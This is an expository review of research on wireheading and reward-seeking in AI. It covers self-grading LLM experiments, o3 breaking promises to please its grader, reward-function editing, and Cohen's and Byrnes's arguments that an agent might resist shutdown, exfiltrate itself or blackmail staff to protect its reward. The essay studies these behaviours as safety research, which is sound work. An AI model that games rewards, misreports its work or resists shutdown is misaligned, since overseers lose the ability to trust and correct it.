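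One objection is that the agent would need an accurate model. Hibbard replies that an agent without one will suffer from much simpler failures than wireheading, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. This is a good answer for gross errors but less reassuring about subtle ones, because an agent could tell a pistol from a hair dryer and still have a poor idea of what should count as a full bin.

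### Does training make a system want reward?

Ring and Orseau could stipulate what their agents cared about. Developers of modern AI can't, because they train a system with rewards and then have to find out what it learned to pursue. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that such a system would probably not learn to pursue the reward itself.

The argument starts from what a reward does during training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods of this kind, a system takes an action a, receives a reward R, and has its internal weights θ changed by

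Δθ = η(R − b)∇log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the system gave to that action, b is a running average of recent rewards, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change. The last term is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. If the reward was better than usual, the action becomes more likely in similar situations, and if it was worse, less likely. The reward is a multiplier in a calculation that the training program carries out, and the system being trained may never observe it. Turner says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that this is different from giving it a goal.

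Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's computations are mostly about trash, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot becomes intelligent enough to understand what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it would want to press the button, since training has not strengthened any thoughts about getting reward. The robot can also foresee that rewarding itself for pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor, so it has the same reason to avoid the button as a paperclip maximizer has to protect its goal. Turner still recommends keeping the button away from the robot until it can understand this, because an accidental press early in training would make further presses more likely.

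Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it need not favor systems that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If a system receives reward only for reaching a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, then training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting to reach the place, and liking red objects. Similarly, natural selection favored organisms that spread their genes, but it did not produce people whose main aim in life is to spread their genes.

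Turner limited this argument to methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust behavior directly and do not plan with an explicit model of the world. He agreed that AIXI would maximize its reward. The disagreement with Bach is therefore about whether the advanced systems people build will resemble AIXI.

### Replies to Turner

One reply in the 2024 LessWrong discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives none. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to choose left. If the experimenter then stops the training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps choosing left forever. As Turner would predict, it learned a habit and is not trying to get reward.

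A network with a memory, trained by the same method but given a record of its past rewards, behaves differently. After a swap, it chooses the wrong lever perhaps five times, receives nothing, and switches to the other one without any change to its weights. It has learned a procedure for finding the reward. So training can produce a system that plans to get reward, even if the training method involves no such planning.

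This example shows that Turner's conclusion does not follow from the training method alone. It doesn't show that the second network would choose a delusion box, because the example includes nothing to want except the payoff. A cognitive neuroscientist in the same discussion goes further, suggesting that more capable agents will pursue reward more consistently because they are better at predicting what will bring it. But most people say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a perfectly rewarding simulated life. The neuroscientist thinks this is partly because people are bad at adding up future rewards and find it easier to imagine the suffering of the family they would leave behind, but another explanation is that they care about their families as well as about reward.

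In December 2025, Turner withdrew one of his original arguments. In 2022 he had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in its training, so thoughts about reward could not be strengthened until other goals were in place. That may be true of people, who care about their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system, but language models read a great deal about reward and reinforcement learning before they receive any reward. Turner now considers it more likely that a model could come to seek reward. A model might do so because it has read that smart AIs always try to maximize their reward, and considers itself a smart AI.

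Turner still thinks the evidence points the other way, and that people misread it because "reward hacking" has two meanings. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that returns the tests' expected answers without solving the problem. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. Specification gaming is common, but reward optimization is rare, at least in the one experiment Turner cites, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which the AI company Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to edit its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

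The line between the two is not entirely clear. In reply to Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one reader mentioned an AI that was told to make a function run faster and instead changed the timer to always return zero. Another reader considered the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of the function itself. That is reasonable, but Ring and Orseau's delusion box also works by changing inputs, and their agents are standard examples of wireheading.

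Readers of the follow-up also objected to the Lebowski theorem because a model usually has no reward signal left to hack once developers finish training and release it. A model that wanted reward might then become confused, or act as though someone were still scoring it. This may change if future systems keep learning while in use, as one reader expected.

One of Turner's predictions could settle part of the dispute. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that, more than 70 percent of the time, takes reward without finishing the task when given a clear choice across many kinds of task. A counterexample would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and its developers must not have instructed it or deliberately trained it to maximize reward.

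### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting ran the most direct test of wireheading in language models by letting models decide their own rewards. They used REINFORCE to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying a movie review as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds on a set of 100 examples.

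In the first of three conditions, the model's reward depended on the quality of its answer. In the second, called Honest, the model also graded its answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, called Selfgrade, the grade was the reward. The Honest and Selfgrade models received the same instructions, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

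In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. When the reward depended on quality, both were about 0.20. The average Selfgrade model overrated its summaries by about 0.92 and its judgments of movie reviews by about 0.20. But the Honest models also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, although they had nothing to gain from it. The link to reward therefore accounted for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation on summaries, and the rest was ordinary overconfidence. On the other two tasks, the Honest models graded themselves accurately or too harshly.

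Africa and Ting describe this as wireheading, and it fits their definition because the models controlled the measurement of their work. The result is weaker evidence about what the models wanted. Whenever a model happened to give itself a high grade, the training update made high grades more likely, and after a few hundred rounds it gave them almost every time, as Turner's account predicts. The model didn't need to know that it was receiving a reward, let alone prefer reward to good summaries.

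The Selfgrade models also didn't really give up useful work to tamper. Their reward didn't depend on the quality of their answers, so the training didn't encourage them to improve. Mistral still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat good work and tampering as two separate sources of reward, but Mistral may just have kept an ability it already had. They also acknowledge that larger models might resist inflating their grades, or do it more subtly.

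### Models that follow the grader

A better test would change what a model believes about its reward and see whether its behavior changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this test to look for reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because the model expects them to score well with whatever grades it. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that wants to please its grader behaves the same way as one that wants to do what its developers intended.

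The researchers made two copies of each model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy read that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy read the reverse. If the first copy used double quotation marks more often than the second, the model was siding with the grader. In symbols, the gap is

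R(grader wants f, leadership wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, leadership wants f),

where R is the share of programs that have some feature f. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, and never how AI models behaved, so the models could not simply imitate an example.

It matters that the grader's preference conflicts with the users', because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because some models recognized prompts that stated them as tests and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

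To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. It was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on the three other sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model.

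They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents about authority in general. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some of the others.

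The same pattern appeared when the choice was about honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could not finish the job without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
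| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so the documents did not make it dishonest. But its dishonesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, since it mostly stopped when it believed that honesty scored better. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

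Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained on coding problems, and which had learned to cheat by editing the files used to test their programs. For the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents didn't mention this kind of cheating, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than how to edit test files.

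This is much better evidence than grade inflation that training can make a model care about its score, but the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training a model on invented documents might also change it in unintended ways, although this would not easily explain why the effect grew during o3's training.

It also isn't evidence for the Lebowski theorem, because none of these models could set its own score. The late version of o3 broke its promise in order to finish its work, because it believed the grader rewarded finished work. A model can seek reward in this sense without meeting Turner's stricter condition, which requires it to prefer reward even when the task remains undone.

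The method also doesn't reveal why a model wants a high score. The model might value the score for its own sake, or it might want the grader's approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a system that wants developers to select it for use and would give up reward to improve its chances. Such a system would have no use for a delusion box, because a perfect score that only it could see would not make developers more likely to deploy it.

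## Would an agent that controls its reward leave the world alone?

Suppose a future AI wanted its reward signal to be high and had found a way to hold it at the maximum. If the Lebowski theorem is right, the AI would be content and ignore everyone else. But it could still lose its reward if someone switched it off, repaired the part it tampered with, or diverted its electricity to another use. If it cares about future reward, it has a reason to stop them.

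Bostrom's 2014 book describes how an AI may turn most of the available resources into equipment that serves its goal, at humanity's expense. He calls this infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes from an online reading group, summarizes the chapter. For a machine that has taken over its own reward, useful equipment would include spare power supplies and defenses against anyone who might interfere.

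### Why a reward would need protection

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a more formal version of the argument. The agent it describes starts without knowing what it is rewarded for and has to learn this from experience.

Suppose people send the can-collecting robot a number every evening to show how pleased they are with the state of the office. The robot might think its reward depends on the office, or on whatever number reaches its receiver. Everything it has seen fits both hypotheses. To find out which is right, it could interfere with the receiver once, so that a high number arrives on a day when the office is a mess. The test can only support the second hypothesis, because the robot's reward is the number that arrives. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the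 reward was itself what satisfied people.

The robot now has a reason to gain and keep control of the number. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that reads its reward through a camera. The agent can always use more energy to make it slightly more likely that the camera keeps seeing the right number. People need energy too, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete us for it, leaving none for growing food.

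The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes adds that a machine could get help from outside. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he imagines an AI in a laboratory that wants only to wirehead. If it could secretly send a copy of itself onto the internet, the copy could gain money and power, then blackmail the laboratory's staff into setting the original's reward to the maximum.

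### The time horizon

Protecting a reward takes time, and an agent may have to go without reward while it does so. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, and that at every step there is a 1 percent chance that someone switches it off for good. It can carry on like this, or it can first spend ten unpaid steps on defenses that cut the chance to 0.1 percent. With discount factor γ, idling is worth

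1/(1 − 0.99γ),

and defending is worth

(0.99γ)¹⁰/(1 − 0.999γ).

The numerator in the second formula is there because the agent has to survive the ten steps and wait for them to pass.

| Discount factor | Value of idling | Value of defending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 74 |
| 0.978 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 3.1 |

The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 leaves the off-switch alone because it would lose about 6.3 during the ten steps without reward and gain only about 0.2 afterward. The more patient agent would lose about 9 and gain about 33.

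These discount factors mean little unless we know how long a step lasts. If a step lasts a second, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a reward ten minutes away about 0.24 percent of its full weight. If a step lasts a day, the agent gives a reward two months away more than half of its full weight.

A patient agent might also leave the world alone for other reasons. If a failed attempt at defense meant that people would switch it off immediately, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would try only if it thought its chance of success was above about 68 percent. If the chance of a switch-off were already only 0.2 percent at each step, idling would be worth more than defending (83 versus 81). The argument therefore applies to agents that are far-sighted, strong enough to expect to succeed, and at enough risk of being switched off to gain from defending themselves.

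### What the argument assumes

Cohen defended the argument in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The argument rests on six assumptions, and Cohen discusses possible exceptions to each.

One assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as a human at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, including about where its reward comes from. Turner's view that training need not make a system want reward suggests an objection, because such a system might never think about where its reward comes from. Cohen replies by imagining an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must find out what raises the score and then do that. Cohen argues that an agent that had learned this strategy would discover that it works elsewhere too.

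Critics point out that humans learn from rewards in the brain but don't spend their lives trying to maximize dopamine. Cohen answers that humans are not pure reinforcement learners, because they also have innate desires, such as sexual attraction, which many people feel before any experience could have reinforced it. This is a good answer to the human analogy, but the video-game example shows only that a general learner must be able to pursue reward when a task calls for it. People who spend an evening trying to get a high score don't usually still care about it at work the next day.

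Cohen also assumes that the agent will rationally weigh the benefits and drawbacks of learning. He accepts that there could be exceptions, including a deliberately pessimistic agent he designed and systems whose training keeps them close to imitating humans. But he expects imitation to become much less useful once AI generally outperforms people.

The argument assumes that the agent is not strongly biased against the hypothesis that reward is just a physical signal. An agent that had only seen chessboards probably would be biased against it, because "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a much simpler theory than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. Cohen grants this, but thinks most economically valuable work requires an agent to deal with the real world. When a simplified problem would help, a very advanced agent could set one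 up for itself better than its designers could.

The agent must also lose little by running the test that separates the two hypotheses. An agent with a short horizon might lose a lot, since even a brief test could use up much of the time it cares about. Cohen agrees that this would undermine the argument, but expects many people to want agents that plan for the long term.

Another assumption is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Locking an agent in a sealed room could supply such an argument, but Cohen thinks few developers would go to the trouble unless the law required it.

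Finally, the argument assumes that an advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent whenever winning is possible. One could doubt that any AI will become that much better than humans at controlling resources and infrastructure. Cohen doesn't claim that a human-level system could win, and gives no date by which a stronger one will exist. In the example above, the agent's chance of success rises above 68 percent because of this assumption.

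Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39 percent or more, using figures that he chose to be optimistic. He gives only a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent whose builders ignore the problem will happen to break at least one of the assumptions. These numbers also depend on guesses about which countries will pass laws and whether they will enforce them, so they don't measure the strength of the argument about reward. But the assumptions do show where someone could intervene, and of these, designers have the most direct control over the length of the horizon.

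### Which agents would stay quiet?

The agent's reward in the example is already capped at 1 per step, but it still defends itself because it wants as many steps as possible. A cap on the lifetime total works better. If the patient agent wanted 20 units of reward and had no use for more, idling would be worth 16.6 and defending 14.8, so it would idle. With a cap of 100, idling would be worth 44 and defending 50, so it would defend itself. The agent switches from idling to defending at a cap of a little over 50.

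Even a low cap on reward might fail if the agent could doubt that it had reached the cap. *Superintelligence 12* gives Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still gain by becoming more certain that there are ten. An agent that wants a total amount of reward has less to check than one that wants objects in the world, but it might still doubt its memory.

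An agent whose reward has no maximum is much more dangerous. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), describes a machine that converts all the matter in the universe into memory so that it can store a larger number as its reward. Each additional bit roughly doubles the largest number it can store. Suppose adding a bit takes one step without reward, with the same 1 percent risk of a switch-off. Adding one more bit before collecting the reward then multiplies the reward's expected value by 2 × 0.99 × γ, which is more than 1 whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.505. So even the agent with a discount factor of 0.9, which chose to idle before, would now keep adding memory. By this reasoning it would never stop to collect the reward, because adding another bit first would always increase the expected value.

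The patient agent would not shorten its own horizon to avoid having to worry about the future. If it set its discount factor to 0, it would idle from then on, and by its present standard idling is worth 50 when it could have 74. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has no reason to become more patient either. This stability depends on the weight given to future reward shrinking by the same proportion at every step. Many people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and an agent that did this might prefer to idle today but want its later self to build defenses. If it could edit itself, it might change itself so that it would build them later.

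For a similar reason, a competent agent wouldn't deal with the risk of being switched off by editing its beliefs to say that this will never happen. It would judge the edit by its current beliefs and see that the risk would remain. A less careful program might make a similar change by accident. Yampolskiy recounts that Lenat sometimes arrived in the morning to find EURISKO "dead". During the night it had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and had then avoided errors by doing nothing.

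Designers could instead make the agent plan as though nobody will ever press its off-switch, so that it has no reason to guard the switch. Cohen objects that the agent could still foresee that someone might unplug or bomb it. It might therefore create a helper program to protect its reward. If people then pressed the off-switch, the helper, a powerful agent itself, would keep guarding the reward channel of a computer that was no longer running.

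An agent might also prefer hiding to fighting. It needs only its reward mechanism and a power supply, so it could take both somewhere remote, perhaps into space, and leave people alone. Suppose hiding takes five steps without reward and cuts the risk to 0.2 percent. Hiding is then worth about 75 to the patient agent, slightly more than the 74 it gets from defending. But people who had built one superintelligent machine could build another, and the new one might come looking for the first one's resources. The agent might therefore decide it was safer to stop them before it left. It would also need enough energy to last as long as it wanted to exist. Hiding is the better plan only if both problems are small, and the agent would still have to escape first.

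### Designing an agent with a short horizon

Bostrom suggested a way to give an AI a short horizon without making each task short. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *Reward button alignment* (2025), the AI values secret strings of numbers that its operators hand out one at a time. It can't obtain them by wireheading, and the operators can destroy them if it tries to seize them. The first string gives it 99 percent of the utility it could ever have, the second 99 percent of what remains, and so on.

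Suppose the AI believes that rebelling carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next string, and that cooperating always keeps the risk below 1 percent. Cooperating is then worth more than 0.99 of the maximum. Rebelling is worth at most

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802,

even if it guarantees every later string. The AI therefore cooperates. Bostrom saw that this could fail if the AI didn't trust its operators, who might change their minds, raise their standards or become incapacitated. Byrnes thinks the basic idea could be adapted to systems that learn their goals in training, but that it would be only slightly better than a reward button on a wall.

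*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposes a stricter design. Its agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI works in episodes and tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. If the operator leaves the room, the episode ends. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it is trying to maximize. Gaining power over the outside world therefore wouldn't increase that reward, even if BoMAI knew exactly how to do it.

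BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it might wrongly come to believe that events outside the room affect its current reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalize theories that take a lot of memory to compute. They assume that any accurate theory in which outside events affect current reward needs more memory than a correct theory in which they don't. Given this assumption, they prove that with a severe enough penalty the agent will very probably settle on harmless theories and keep to them. They also prove that it will eventually earn reward at least as well as the human who guides its exploration.

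"Asymptotically" in the title means that the proof covers only the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans about the outside. Their evidence for the assumption about memory is also modest. Among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

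BoMAI might still give convincing but false answers, because its reward depends on what the operator believes. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this by trial and error, since a wrong answer would not be catastrophic. They take more seriously the risk of blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. BoMAI wouldn't care whether the damage happened, and it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing.

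No real computer could run BoMAI, so its value is as a proof that a generally intelligent agent doesn't have to seek power. BoMAI's restrictions would also rule out much of what people want from AI. For example, Byrnes imagines giving an AI $100,000 and promising to press its reward button if it turns the money into $1 billion and a year of checks finds no lawbreaking. Only an agent that cares about rewards more than a year away would accept, and that agent would also have a reason to protect the button.

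### Leaving the reward easy to hack

Another proposal is to allow wireheading and use it as a safety measure. AI systems become capable through training, so a system that discovered how to hack its reward early in training would have no further reason to become smarter, and would get stuck at a level where it could do little harm. If so, research that makes rewards harder to tamper with could be dangerous, because a system would then have to become much more capable before it could break the protection.

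The valve could work on a particular machine, since a machine too weak to expect to win a conflict would have reason to idle. But its developers would not keep it that way. Yampolskiy notes the view that nobody would have a reason to pay for machines that gave themselves reward and ignored their orders. Developers who found they had built one would switch it off, make the reward harder to reach, and try again. They would do this even if every safety researcher refused to help, because they want their products to work. After enough attempts, the first machine to get past the added protections and control its reward might also be able to defend itself.

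### Giving an AI what it wants

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers give an AI the reward it wants, so that the AI doesn't need to take it. If an AI wants a high score, for example, developers can record one at almost no cost. If it wants training to reinforce its behavior, they can apply the update to a copy they never use. They would keep providing the reward as long as they didn't catch the AI undermining their control, and might add a small bonus for good work.

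To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice on real tasks between a guaranteed payment and a 99 percent chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most, with some neutral outcome if it lost. They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two. An AI whose preferences were all inexpensive to satisfy should then have no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success was above 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying. If it was 90 percent confident, the threshold would be about 89 percent, compared with 68 percent for the agent in the earlier example, which faced a constant threat of being switched off.

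Redwood Research also hopes that the AI would do better work if its score were already secure. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but it is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when it finds food elsewhere. Developers want AI to do safety research that they can't fully check, and an AI preoccupied with its score might produce work that only looks good. Without that preoccupation, any genuine wish to help might have more influence on what it did.

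Satisfying some of an AI's preferences could also let worse ones guide its actions. If nine-tenths of an AI's motivation was a wish for reward and one-tenth was a wish for power, satisfying the first would leave the second to guide what it does, although the AI would still have reward to lose if developers caught it seeking power. And no amount of reward would satisfy a model that wants reward only as a means to something else, which *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by researchers at Apollo Research, calls instrumental reward-seeking.

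A satisfied AI might also give up after a program fails its tests several times. Further training might restore its effort, but could also make it harder to satisfy. Redwood Research suggests measuring how much less useful the AI becomes before adopting the scheme widely.

Finding out what an AI wants may be the largest obstacle at present. When the proposal's author presented Claude Opus 4.6 with a version of the choice, the model generally denied having the relevant preferences. The denials may have been accurate, or the model may have been trying to avoid looking bad.

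A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, suggests giving the AI a known preference in advance. Developers would encourage it to care about its score on the current task, so that any cheating it learned in training would strengthen that preference rather than a more dangerous one. Once the AI was deployed, they would satisfy the preference by telling it that its score was already perfect. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports early experiments in which this approach reduced cheating that training had reinforced.

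Redwood Research does not expect payment to work indefinitely. An AI vastly more powerful than humanity could be almost certain of winning, and could then secure its reward without relying on anyone's promise.

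## Would an agent driven by prediction or curiosity withdraw from the world?

Some theories of the mind replace the reward signal with prediction. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, every living thing acts to minimize surprise. In predictive processing, a related family of theories, the brain's core aim is to make as few errors as possible in predicting what it will sense. Critics object that nothing is easier to predict than a dark, silent room, so a creature with this aim should find one and stay there. An AI built on the same principle might do the same. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used the delusion box to feed itself an easily predicted sequence, but a dark, silent room would work nearly as well.

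### How surprising is a dark room?

In information theory, the surprise of an observation s is minus the logarithm of its probability:

surprise(s) = −log₂ p(s).

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A certain observation has a surprise of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. Friston's "free energy" is never smaller than the surprise and is easier for a brain to calculate.

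Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, reply that the probability used to calculate surprise has to come from the creature's own model of the world. Suppose, with invented figures, that a creature expects bright light 90 percent of the time, dusk 9 percent and darkness 1 percent. The surprise of bright light is then −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and that of darkness is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. The signals in the dark room never vary, but each one surprises this creature more than forty times as much as bright light does, so it leaves. An animal with the opposite expectations would stay, and Friston and colleagues point out that some species have evolved to live in caves.

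Their paper is written as a conversation in which Thornton imagines robots that film football matches and try to minimize surprise. The robots all follow this rule but have different expectations, so they react differently when a pink elephant walks onto the pitch. A robot that expects pictures made up of blobs sees a pink blob and does nothing. One that expects every patch of a picture to have a texture wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. One that expects what a human spectator would expect flees the stadium.

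Expectations can also change with experience. Suppose the creature learns by counting, and its original expectations count as much as 100 past observations, one of them dark. If someone locks it in the room for 890 more observations, it will expect darkness 90 percent of the time, and light will carry about 3.5 bits of surprise. It then has no reason to leave when the door opens. The reply therefore gives a lasting reason to avoid the dark only if some of the creature's expectations resist change from experience.

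### Are the expectations desires by another name?

Hunger might not force a prediction-driven creature to leave a dark room, because hunger there is easy to predict. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone make this point by quoting the philosopher Colin Klein, who says he could predict its course perfectly well: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die."

In "The Dark Room Problem", Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone accept that a creature that predicts it won't linger in dark rooms has a reason to leave. But they argue that this explanation is either false, because we don't really make such predictions, or trivial, because it would fit any behavior. By the same reasoning, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. B. F. Skinner had similar trouble when he tried to explain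 all behavior by reinforcement. He said that people who talk to themselves when nobody rewards them for it are reinforcing themselves, and Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation has no content.

Reducing prediction error also doesn't always require action. A thirsty person who predicts drinking, but isn't drinking, can remove the error by finding water or by changing the prediction, and changing the prediction is often easier. If the prediction couldn't be revised, the person would have to drink, but people on hunger strikes or religious fasts seem to revise exactly such predictions.

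Two groups replied. In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark say that creatures make optimistic predictions, such as that they will have enough glucose in their blood even during a famine, and act to make them come true. Each prediction has a "precision", roughly the creature's confidence in it, which helps determine whether the creature responds to an error by changing its prediction or its behavior. In a hunger striker, social expectations temporarily have more precision than bodily ones. They see no essential difference between desires and predictions.

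Sun and Firestone answer in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* by imagining a dark room with a thermostat and an intravenous drip that keep every bodily state where it should be. Most people would still want to leave. The creature's optimistic predictions could include seeing friends and going on hikes, but which predictions count as optimistic depends on what someone wants, so the explanation again relies on desires. Predictions that people hope will turn out wrong are even harder to explain this way. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to intervene, but a mind that acts to fulfill its predictions should drink more.

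Sun and Firestone seem right that the expectations function as desires. Some supporters of the theory call them "prior preferences". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that which state minimizes free energy depends on whether the agent has them. This is a serious problem for a theory that was supposed to explain human motives by prediction alone. It matters less for forecasting what a machine would do, because its designers or its training would have supplied the expectations, whatever we call them. A can-collecting robot with an unshakable expectation of a full bin would go out and look for cans, while a robot with no fixed expectations could settle in a dark room. Developers already train language models to reduce their prediction error on text, but a model doesn't choose its training text, so it can't reduce the error by picking text that is easy to predict.

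### Leaving the room to learn

A creature might avoid the dark without being inclined to explore. If it expected a warm, well-lit burrow, it would leave the dark room for the burrow and stay there. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* therefore treats why creatures explore and why they avoid empty places as separate questions.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues give the second reply to Sun and Firestone in *Curious Inferences* (2020). They argue that a creature that wants to minimize surprise over the long run should explore, accepting some surprise now in order to predict better later. Formally, it minimizes expected free energy, which is lower for actions expected to produce observations that would greatly change the creature's beliefs.

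Thinking further ahead would not be enough to make the creature leave the room. If the room were certain to stay dark and the creature had come to expect darkness, it would never need to know about the outside, and staying would minimize its total future surprise. It leaves because gaining information lowers the quantity it minimizes. Seth and colleagues say that this effect follows from the mathematics and is not an ad hoc addition. They concede that their approach may not explain the details of why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues never specify how long the long run is, and that a terminally ill patient who finally takes a dream trip has little time left to use better predictions.

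### Rewarding surprise

Engineers have also built agents with the reverse drive. In many tasks reward is so rare that an agent acting at random never finds any, so the designers add a reward for curiosity. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define it as

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action),

where p comes from a model that the agent trains as it goes along. This is surprise again, but now the agent tries to maximize it. Familiar places become predictable and stop paying, so the agent moves on. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991.

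Burda and colleagues gave agents this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games. The agents never saw the score, but the best-performing version scored higher than random play in about three-quarters of the Atari games. Another agent got through more than 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

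The agents also learned to avoid dying, although they were not penalized for it. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so agents rewarded only for surprise had a reason to stay alive. The researchers suggest that the agents scored points partly because game designers reward progress with new sights. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

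### The noisy television

An agent that maximizes surprise has its own version of the dark room. Suppose a new room gives it 10 bits of surprise on the first visit, and the amount halves with each later visit, while a fair coin gives 1 bit at every toss. The agent visits the room four times, for 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 bits. A fifth visit would give only 0.625, so it tosses the coin forever. More rooms would postpone this, but a television showing random static could give more surprise than any room from the start, since 200 random black or white dots carry 200 bits per frame. Learning doesn't reduce this surprise, because even a perfect model can't predict the next frame.

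Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents received curiosity rewards and another reward for reaching a distant room. The television drastically slowed their learning, though in long runs some learned to reach the room consistently.

An agent can also fall into this trap without a television. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with widely scattered rewards. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. An agent rewarded for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because at the doorway it couldn't predict which room its next step would leave it in. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity reward averaged 2,497.

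### Remedies

One of the earliest proposals, also from Schmidhuber, was to reward learning progress, meaning the drop in prediction error after the model learns from an observation:

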